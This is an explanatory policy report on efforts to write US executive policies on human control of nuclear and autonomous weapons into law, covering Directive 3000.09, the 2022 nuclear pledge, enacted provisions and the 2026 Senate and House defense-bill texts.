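# Writing Executive Policies on Human Control of Weapons into US Law

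## The two policies and who can change them

The United States has two published policies on human control of its weapons. In the first, from 2022, the government promises to keep a person involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The second, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (the Directive), is an internal Pentagon order on autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets without further action by an operator. Executive officials wrote both policies and can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. Since 2023, some members of Congress have tried to codify the policies, meaning put them into statute. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI as part of its annual defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

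If the Pentagon already requires human control, what a law would add depends partly on how much control the two policies require and how easily someone could undo them. For autonomous weapons, the policies require less control than even some military officers believe.

### The nuclear pledge

A Nuclear Posture Review is the Pentagon's primary statement of nuclear policy. It describes threats, forces and declared policy, but does not bind the next president. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review*, Joe Biden was the fourth president in a row to produce one early in office.

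The pledge is one sentence in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. It commits the United States, "in all cases," to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and ..." presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment." The sentence ends a paragraph on accidental and unauthorized launches, after assurances that US land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that a president would have time to deliberate in the most plausible scenarios.

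The review does not define the four verbs that determine what that sentence covers. On a natural reading, *informing* covers whatever shapes the president's choice beforehand, including the warning that missiles are on their way, the judgment of whether the warning is real, and the options that advisers present. *Executing* covers what happens afterwards, as the order travels to submarines, bombers and missile crews and they carry it out. *Initiate* and *terminate* refer to starting and ending nuclear use, so the pledge covers an order to stop as well as an order to fire. Most of this happens within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, explains in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that NC3 includes the people who advise the president as well as the equipment that carries the orders.

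The word *critical* narrows the promise, but the sentence doesn't list which actions count. *Executing* is also less clear than it looks. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a single attack option, after which autonomous systems already near the enemy strike their targets with no further approval. A human made the decision in that case, but Vaddi leaves open whether a human remained in the loop for every critical action in carrying it out. Vaddi adds that no US nuclear delivery system works this way today.

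The sentence never mentions artificial intelligence, although AI was the reason for writing it. The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* in its 2021 final report urged the government to state publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to include the statement in the next posture review. Even before anyone proposed putting the pledge into a statute, the commission meant it to restate existing policy. It wanted to "cement and highlight existing U.S. policy," and quoted a 2020 Pentagon handbook under which any use of nuclear weapons needs the president's explicit authorization.

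The commission's version was also narrower than the final policy. It concerned the authorization of nuclear use, and in a note the commissioners accepted that AI should help with early warning, launch detection and the cross-checking of sensors. The review added the word *informing*, which extends the promise of human control to those tasks. AI can still help with them. A computer may flag a launch, for example, as long as a person is involved before the warning reaches the president. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that people who summarize the policy as "no AI in NC3" have it profoundly wrong.

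McGuire suggested in mid-2021 that the United States renounce AI for nuclear decision-making, and remembers Defense Department staff responding, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" By this account, the sentence got into the review almost because the department had "bigger fish to fry." This is one participant's recollection years later, and McGuire has reason to be proud of the result, but it fits the text, which is a single sentence that assigns no office to carry it out. McGuire also draws the firm line at the first decision to use a nuclear weapon, and expects that commanders would delegate a good deal, perhaps to AI, once a nuclear war has begun. The pledge doesn't stop at first use, since it also covers decisions to end nuclear use.

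Much of the wording first became public in August 2022, two months before the review came out, in a paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) presents the versions side by side, including one from May 2026 in which the Trump administration repeated the pledge with small changes.

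### The Directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has not promised to keep a human in the loop for non-nuclear weapons. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), an essay in the magazine Providence, called the nuclear pledge the only mention of a human in the loop in the department's strategy and policy.

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Directive in November 2012. It had a ten-year term, according to an article in Lawfare, and the Pentagon revised it when the term ended. Kathleen Hicks, who held the same post under Biden, approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, whose office led the revision, called it "not a major policy change." The Directive binds only the Defense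 Department. It does not cover the CIA, a gap that Human Rights Watch raised in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). It also does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

The Directive's definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not. A "fire and forget" missile is usually semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even though nobody steers it after launch. The Directive also recognizes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves while a person watches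 and can stop the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

In 2012 the first of these definitions contained the words "human operator," as a contemporary notice by the Federation of American Scientists shows. The 2023 version dropped "human," which makes little difference because the newer glossary defines an operator as a person. The old wording is still quoted, however, even in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress.

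Most public debate uses a different vocabulary, built on the image of a loop that runs from finding a target to attacking it. The Congressional Research Service matches the two sets of terms:

- A human is *in the loop* when the weapon engages only what a person has selected (semi-autonomous).
- A human is *on the loop* when the weapon selects its own targets but a person can monitor and halt it (operator-supervised).
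- A human is *out of the loop* when the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human involvement (fully autonomous).

A weapon's category depends on how soldiers use it as much as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can fly a whole mission by itself, and Anduril markets it as having an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described operators who make the final call on each attack, which puts them in the loop. The article also notes that the Harpy, an Israeli drone of the early 1990s, could already find and destroy enemy radars unaided, so it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

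The Directive requires all these weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Judgment here is broader than control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the requirement is essentially that a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The US government explained in a 2018 white paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting. One argument for this flexibility is that a ship's crew under missile attack has only seconds to respond, and having to approve every shot could sink the ship. But a standard this flexible is also hard to violate, and it would remain so if copied into a statute.

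Other parts of the text are firmer. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that match its users' intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. It must also pass realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat it, and lawyers must review it for compliance with the law of war.

### The review, the exemptions and the waiver

The strongest check is the requirement that senior officials approve an autonomous weapon twice. Three must approve it before it enters formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, they must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials look mainly at designs and plans to check whether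 the weapon leaves room for human judgment, whether it accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether a sound test program exists. In the second, they need results, including a demonstration that trained operators can understand the system and switch it off. An approved weapon must repeat the whole process if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

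The process starts late because formal development begins only after a program has matured its technology. Experiments and early prototypes therefore need no senior approval. A War on the Rocks article by former insiders lists the belief that they do among the myths that have slowed the Pentagon's work on autonomy.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks;
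- operator-supervised weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions cover only attacks on materiel, so a supervised gun that selected people as targets would still need approval. Exempt weapons must still meet the human judgment standard and pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews. The 2012 version could be misread on this point, and Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that the revision made clear the policy contained a list of exemptions from review "rather than a list of what you can or can't do."

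In cases of "urgent military need," any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The Department of Defense text does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last. The general duty to allow for human judgment still applies under a waiver, but no senior official outside the program has to certify that the weapon meets it.

### What the Directive does not forbid

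The Directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, but many people, including some at the Pentagon, believe it does one or the other. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the department's office for countering small drones, said that policy gave the military no authority to take a human out of the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* responded, "He is simply wrong." Both were discussing the 2012 version, but the confusion continued after the 2023 revision. In June 2026 a Defense Department official again described the Directive as keeping a human in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

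The text of the 2023 Directive supports neither belief. Its body does not contain the phrase "in the loop," and it sets out an elaborate procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which a ban would be unlikely to include. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the Directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." The War on the Rocks article recommends dropping terms like "in the loop" for these weapons because they suggest that somebody is watching at every moment.

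The review is more than a formality, because for a weapon that fails it, the Directive's flow chart ends in an instruction not to develop or field the weapon. Outsiders cannot tell how often the review has stopped a weapon. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, as DefenseScoop noted in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), and the Congressional Research Service found that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

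The Pentagon has promised a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the Directive requires human judgment but lets Pentagon officials decide how much. A law that copied the Directive would therefore leave autonomous weapons legal.

### Who can change them

The instruments that could hold these policies differ in who can undo them. The table runs roughly from the loosest to the firmest.

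| Instrument | Who can change it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Posture review | The current administration | A new review, or a decision to ignore the old one |
| Pentagon directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | A signature on a new version |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | A signature |
| Statement of policy in a statute | Congress, with the president or over a veto | A new statute |
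| Binding statute | Congress, with the president or over a veto | A new statute |
| Funding prohibition | Congress, with the president or over a veto | A new statute, or mere expiry if the ban covers one year's money |

The first three are within the executive branch, where the president outranks everyone. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum, NSPM-11, to update the Directive within 90 days, DefenseScoop reported. A 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to tell Congress about any change to the Directive within 30 days, but the secretary does not need its consent. A posture review is even less binding. The Directive assigns duties to named officials and stands until someone replaces or cancels it, while the nuclear pledge assigns no duties to any official.

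Durability increases most between the third and fourth rows of the table. A president who wants a statute repealed needs majorities in both chambers, and a Congress that wants to repeal one against the president's wishes needs two-thirds of each. A statutory statement of policy is as hard to repeal as any other statute but much easier to disregard, because it declares what the United States intends without ordering or forbidding a particular act. Congress has already enacted one on AI and nuclear weapons, in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, where the operative verb is "should."

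A binding statute imposes legal requirements. For example, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that would add requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons to title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. How strict such a law is depends on its exceptions, and it can include a waiver as broad as the Directive's.

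A funding prohibition bars the government from spending money on a stated purpose. The Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury except under an appropriation made by law, so a president has little room to argue that the limit is only advice. The Congressional Research Service lists a restriction on funds among the options open to Congress, along with codifying the Directive or requiring more notice from the Pentagon. A funding prohibition is the firmest instrument in the table, but Congress often attaches such bans to a single year's funding, so it can also be the shortest-lived.

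The Department of Defense's name shows the difference between an executive order and a law. In September 2025, President Trump signed an order that gave the department a secondary name, the Department of War. The order could not replace the legal name because a statute sets it.

Most of the statutory proposals are provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes spending for the coming fiscal year, though separate appropriations acts supply the money. The armed services committees of the House and the Senate each draft a version, and each chamber debates, amends and passes its own. Negotiators from both chambers then agree on a single text, which both must pass before the president signs or vetoes it. Congress has completed an NDAA every year since 1961, which makes the bill an attractive place to put a measure that might never get a vote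 by itself. But a provision in one committee's draft can still be dropped on the floor or in the negotiations. For fiscal year 2027, the two committees started with different texts. According to the Arms Control Association, the House committee's shorter text instructs the Pentagon to update the Directive and to take into account many of the issues that the Senate bill covers.

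## What Congress has enacted and what is proposed

Congress has enacted one policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons and several reporting requirements on autonomous weapons. None of these laws forbids a weapon or requires a person to approve an attack. Stricter rules exist only in bills, and the furthest along is the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. Much of that text copies the Directive, but it would also place new obligations on the Pentagon.

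### The laws already in force

The nuclear provision, section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." The safeguards it lists are the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person must do before a weapon will fire, such as turning a key. A system that fired unless someone stopped it in time would violate the principle, even if a person were monitoring it.

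Section 1638 covers less than the nuclear pledge because it does not mention actions critical to *informing* the president's decision. If an AI system judged whether missiles were on their way and drew up the president's options, and nobody checked its work, that would break the pledge. It would still be consistent with the clause on human action as long as people carried out the order.

Section 251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the Directive. Section 1066 of the next year's act requires regular reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers of the Directive's senior review. These notices and reports go to the congressional defense committees, so they do little to inform the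 public. Members who object to a change to the Directive must persuade Congress to pass a new law or withhold money.

According to LawAI, a legal research group, the 2026 act also created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to form policy on advanced AI and required a standard way of assessing the AI models that the department uses. These broader provisions require the Pentagon to plan and evaluate, but leave it to set the limits on weapons.

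### The 2023 bill on nuclear launch

In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Buck was the only Republican of the four. The bill would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control," or to have such a system select or engage targets for a launch.

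Congress did not pass this bill, although some websites report that it did. The bill went to the armed services committees, neither of which sent it to the floor, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Section 1638, which Congress enacted in December 2024, addresses the same worry but is much weaker. It contains neither the spending ban nor the phrase "meaningful human control."

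### The bills of 2026

Interest revived in 2026, after the Trump administration began revising Pentagon policy on AI and got into a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. Most of the new bills came from Democrats. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced S. 4113, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced another bill. In the House, Beyer returned to the subject with H.R. 9729.

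Several of the main events took place over nine days in June. On June 2, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that includes a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Senator Mark Kelly introduced another bill on June 4. On June 5, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced their bill on June 8, and two days later the Armed Services Committee finished a defense bill that contained most of the Coons-Reed bill.

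The sponsors' positions partly explain the speed. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons holds the same rank on the subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted the sponsors' language into the base text, the draft the committee works from. This matters more to the text's prospects than the number of Democratic bills, though it does not show that Republicans outside the committee agree.

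The committee also took substantial parts of Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Representative Suhas Subramanyam supported in the House. The bill's definition of an autonomous weapon returns to the 2012 Directive's phrase "human operator."

Small Wars Journal (2026) described Kelly's provision as codifying the Pentagon's 2023 policy. That is accurate for the standard of human judgment, but the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" does not appear in the Directive, which requires people who authorize or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law. In the bill, the phrase refers to an ability that a human has with respect to a weapon system.

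Press coverage has tended to describe the provision as stronger than it is. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, reported that it would ensure that humans retain authority over the lethal use of force. But humans can be responsible for the use of force without retaining authority over it. For example, a commander who sends an autonomous drone into an area can be responsible for everything it hits without having approved any particular target.

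### What the Senate committee approved

The committee's defense bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has fifteen consecutive sections on artificial intelligence. Section 1647 covers policy on autonomous weapons and the purchase of AI, and section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force. Other sections promote the technology, including one that would build an "ecosystem" for using AI agents "at scale and speed." These agents are software that carries out tasks with some independence.

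The rules on autonomous weapons also both encourage and restrict their use. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and largely endorsed its embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) instead describes a proposed ban. Both accounts fit the text, because the ban applies to lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." An autonomous weapon that meets this standard, which is taken from the Directive, would remain legal.

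The committee tried to make the standard more definite. A system would have to let human operators supervise it, intervene, or end its operation. It would need fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control, and it would have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it. It would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. If a drone struck the wrong truck, for example, investigators could use those records to find out whether a sensor had failed or the software had misclassified what the sensor detected.

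The table compares these requirements with the 2023 Directive.

| Subject | The 2023 Directive | The Senate committee text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" | Copies the standard and adds a second one |
| Senior review | Approval before development and again before fielding | Puts the existing review into statute | Copies |
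| Testing | Realistic tests against an adapting enemy | The same aim, with testing criteria in statute | Mostly copies |
| Legal compliance | Law of war, treaties and rules of engagement | The same, with international law and Pentagon policy also listed | Mostly copies |
| Supervision | Some autonomous weapons may operate without it | Systems must allow supervision and intervention | Goes further |
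| Records | Technology that relevant staff can audit | Records of target selection data and logic | Goes further |
| Failures | No central repository of incidents | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | New |
| People in the United States | Not covered | No use of the technology to monitor, track, profile or target them | New |
| Legal form | Internal Pentagon order | Binding statute | New |

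The row on supervision could matter most. The committee text would require a means of intervening even for weapons that the Directive lets operate unsupervised, although having that means does not ensure that anyone is supervising the weapon.

The rest follows the Directive closely. On testing, for example, the committee would require proof that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries," a phrase taken from the Directive. It would give the job to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office already has a role under the Directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it could have much less money for this testing even if Congress makes the policy law.

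If Congress included the Directive's four exemptions and its waiver in the final law along with the review, the Pentagon would keep much of its present freedom. Without them, even a defensive gun on a ship could need approval from the senior officials.

The limit on domestic use has no counterpart in the Directive, which deals only with weapons. The Arms Control Association found the limit's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the steps in Congress but concluded that important gaps remained in protecting civilians abroad.

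Codification is an ordinary use of a defense bill. The same Senate bill would codify the Pentagon's research security program and its science and technology board, and make "Department of War" the department's legal name. The Arms Control Association says another section would require the creation of a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, while Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the bill would only permit it.

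### The nuclear texts compared

The Senate committee text would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The Arms Control Association calls this prohibition categorical, meaning that it does not depend on how much human judgment is appropriate, as the rule on other weapons does. The 2023 bill had the same aim but would have limited spending instead of banning the conduct directly.

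| Text | Legal form | What it protects or forbids | Compared with the nuclear pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pledge, 2022 | Executive policy | Keeps a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | The existing policy |
| Section 1638, enacted in 2024 | Statement of policy | Protects positive human action in executing the president's decisions | Narrower, because it does not name informing |
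| 2023 nuclear launch bill, lapsed | Funding prohibition | Bars launch, or targeting for launch, without meaningful human control | Narrower but binding |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | Proposed ban | Bars AI from nuclear targeting | Stricter on targeting |
| Senate committee text, 2026 | Proposed ban | Bars AI and autonomous technology from the decision to initiate a launch or detonation | Narrower but binding |

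None of the proposals copies the pledge exactly. The committee concentrated on the decision to start nuclear use, where agreement is probably easiest. It left out the pledge's language on ending nuclear use and on the many actions between a president's order and the arrival of a weapon. It also left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in targeting. Targeting can shape a decision before the president makes it, because the options a president receives are largely lists of things to strike. A law with the committee's wording would make the central promise much harder to undo, but other parts of the pledge would still depend on executive policy.

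### The House version

The House Armed Services Committee left the drafting to the Pentagon, instructing it to update the Directive. The Arms Control Association judges this instruction less specific than the Senate text and more deferential to the Pentagon.

The bill would require the Pentagon to consider certain issues and issue a new Directive, but it would not set the Directive's requirements. The Pentagon could probably claim to have complied whether the new version was stricter or looser than the old one, and a later secretary could revise it again. The Senate text, by contrast, would write minimum requirements into law, which officials could add to but not remove.

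The House approach also overlaps with what President Trump has already ordered in NSPM-11, which he signed the same week the committee considered its bill. The House text would mainly add a list of subjects that the department has to consider and a duty to Congress that would remain in force if the president withdrew the memorandum.

### Where the defense bill stands

Either approach depends on whether the whole defense bill becomes law, and both chambers have had trouble with the bill for fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House committee approved its version by 44 to 12, but the full House rejected the terms for debating the bill on June 30 and did not pass it until July 22, by 216 to 212. The House also included the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act in the text it sent to the Senate, so a dispute unrelated to weapons now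 affects the negotiations.

The Senate committee wrote its bill almost entirely in closed session and approved it by 18 to 9. On July 14, the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to limit debate on whether to take up the bill, ten votes short of the 60 needed. The majority leader kept open the possibility of another vote, and LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records a further motion to take up the bill on July 27.

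The House and Senate can begin negotiations without the Senate passing its own version of the bill. On September 18, the watchdog group POGO wrote that negotiations were about to start and that the Senate might rely on the committee's bill alone. The rules on autonomous weapons would then enter the talks without the full Senate having debated, amended or voted on them. Negotiators could keep those rules, adopt the House instruction, combine the two or drop both.

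A late finish would not be unusual. Since fiscal year 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service, the annual act has become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on October 1, and presidents signed the last three in the second half of December. On October 22, 2026, while the bill was still unfinished, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust limits in the bill.

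## The case that a statute would add nothing

The simplest objection to these bills is that they would change nothing. Many of the people who raise it agree that a human should decide on nuclear use, and some have worked in the nuclear forces. They argue that policy already requires this, that nobody in command wants to hand the decision to a machine, that a statute would be as vague as the policy it copied, or that the bills are mainly a way for members of Congress to take a popular position.

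### Existing policy already covers it

The premises of this argument are that the Pentagon's policies already contain the limits the bills would impose, and that the people bound by those policies obey them. A statute with the same content would therefore not change anyone's conduct.

In February 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use of its AI by saying that current safeguards were enough. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports him saying that the department had been issuing regulations on autonomy for years, covering problems such as a drone swarm that approaches a base too fast for humans to react. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that a Pentagon spokesperson had recently denied any actual or planned change to the rule that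 a human stays in the loop on nuclear weapons.

Michael was objecting to a company's contract terms, and said that new limits were a matter for Congress, the president and the agencies. Michael cited "a robust set of laws" on surveillance, but on autonomy cited regulations that the department had written for itself. A bill that repeated those regulations would duplicate a policy but not a law. Two opponents of the 2023 nuclear launch bill, the retired Air Force colonel Curtis McGiffin and the deterrence specialist Adam Lowther, recognized this difference in 19FortyFive's *The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is Bad Legislation*, writing that the bill would codify existing policy and that its goal was "to ensure the next president cannot change this policy."

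Michael Horowitz, whose office revised the Directive in 2023, has a better version of the argument because it relies on law. He told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that what keeps humans involved in battlefield decisions "actually has nothing to do with" the Directive, which governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Decisions to use force come under separate guidance, which military lawyers wrote to meet treaty obligations. Commanders must distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid disproportionate civilian harm, whether they use a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. A bill that said only that humans are responsible for the use of force would repeat existing law.

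But those obligations fall on the people who use a weapon. They don't require the Pentagon to put a new weapon through two senior reviews or keep records of how it chose its targets. They also don't require that a person make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

Horowitz's argument also assumes that the Pentagon will follow the law and its own rules. When Schneider doubted this, Horowitz replied that such a failure would be a problem of the Pentagon not obeying the law, and would have little to do with autonomous weapons in particular. That is a fair answer, but it also means that a statute could do only so much, since a department that ignored the laws of war might ignore a new law too. A statute would matter most if the department obeyed the law but felt free to rewrite its own policies.

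### Nobody wants a machine to decide

A ban restrains only people who would otherwise do what it forbids, so a ban on automated launch restrains no one if no president wants to give up the launch decision and no commander wants a machine to make it.

There is good evidence for the premise. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. A month later, he said that the command did not have, and would never have, a machine like the one that controls US missiles in the film *WarGames*, according to the same magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, the Senate Armed Services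 Committee asked Correll, the next nominee for the post, whether the president should be the sole authority for authorizing and terminating nuclear use, and he answered "Yes." The question was about proposals to limit the president's power, but a machine with launch authority would also conflict with his answer.

Nuclear states have reason to guard the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes control over access to the weapons as a high security priority for all of them. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI, but chose to leave the decision to the president. McGuire added that automation would bring substantial risk for minimal benefit. The United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders,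 and it expects its crews to obey a president's order.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, for a war in which its leaders feared losing command of their forces. Once they had activated it, the system could launch the remaining missiles if contact with the leadership failed. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, cite David Hoffman's history, which calls the system "ultrafast and automated" once activated. They also cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said it had been improved and still worked. In Hoffman's account, however, duty officers in a bunker would send the final command, so Perimeter may be closer to delegating the decision to junior officers than to giving it to a machine. Even so, Soviet leaders were willing to arrange in advance for a launch that they would not order at the time.

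According to McGuire, Russia built its system because it doubted that its own people would use the weapons and worried that its chain of command might not survive a first strike. If so, the United States' reluctance to automate depends on its confidence in its own people and communications, and that confidence could change.

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shortening the time available to respond to an attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, while a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. They suggested that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system" based on AI. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. They said this would go well beyond Perimeter, because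 the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

They offered the system as one of four options. The others were forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning of an attack, and deployments that would put adversaries under the same time pressure. They also acknowledged that AI often fails and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time rather than any one solution.

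The article got attention, much of it hostile. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, told readers of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the article proposed giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue." Air University, the Air Force's own university, also posted the article online as *America Needs a Dead Hand*. People in military education evidently thought it worth reading, though this doesn't mean that the Air Force endorsed it. The proposal never became policy, and Cotton's remarks five years later rejected it in substance.

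The two authors returned to the idea when they attacked the 2023 bill. In 19FortyFive they compared a president's advance decision to the instructions a patient leaves for doctors, and wrote that such a system could deter adversaries "by its very existence," much as Perimeter does. Yet they also wrote that a ban would solve no real problem and create "a bogeyman that does not exist." These claims conflict, because a ban would forbid something that at least two experienced specialists think the United States may need. They could reply that a president who decides in advance is still in control. But a machine would judge whether an attack was real, and a mistake could start a nuclear war.

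The incentives could also shift for reasons unrelated to this proposal. A president with submarines that can survive a first strike doesn't have to decide within six minutes. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the United States cannot count on hiding submarines that large over the next five to ten years, although Vaddi thought the danger was not close. If submarines became easier to find, a president would be under more pressure to respond quickly.

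The claim that nobody wants more automation is already false for conventional weapons. In March 2026, SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that in October, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and the service secretaries discussed a new Autonomous Warfare Command that would have a component in each service. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects competition to push militaries toward more autonomy than people can effectively supervise, so that they have to trust the machines.

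Horowitz is less worried, because soldiers whose lives depend on their weapons have strong reasons to want reliable ones. But a weapon can be reliable and still leave little to human judgment. If a machine chose targets more accurately than a tired operator, a commander who cared about reliability would have a reason to remove the operator. Horowitz also concedes that the incentives and training that discipline troops in the field may not apply to senior leaders, who may trust AI tools too much.

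### A vague phrase stays vague

The nuclear pledge doesn't define "in the loop," and the Directive doesn't say how much human judgment is "appropriate." If Congress copied these phrases without defining them, officials would still decide what they meant, and the statute would allow whatever the policy allows.

Senator Markey proposed almost exactly such a text in July 2024. His amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), would have declared most of the nuclear pledge to be US policy, in nearly the same words. It kept the quotation marks around "in the loop" and did not explain the phrase, which leaves room for quite different practices. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials say that humans will always be "in or at least on the loop." A person on the loop may only be watching a system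 that acts unless someone stops it.

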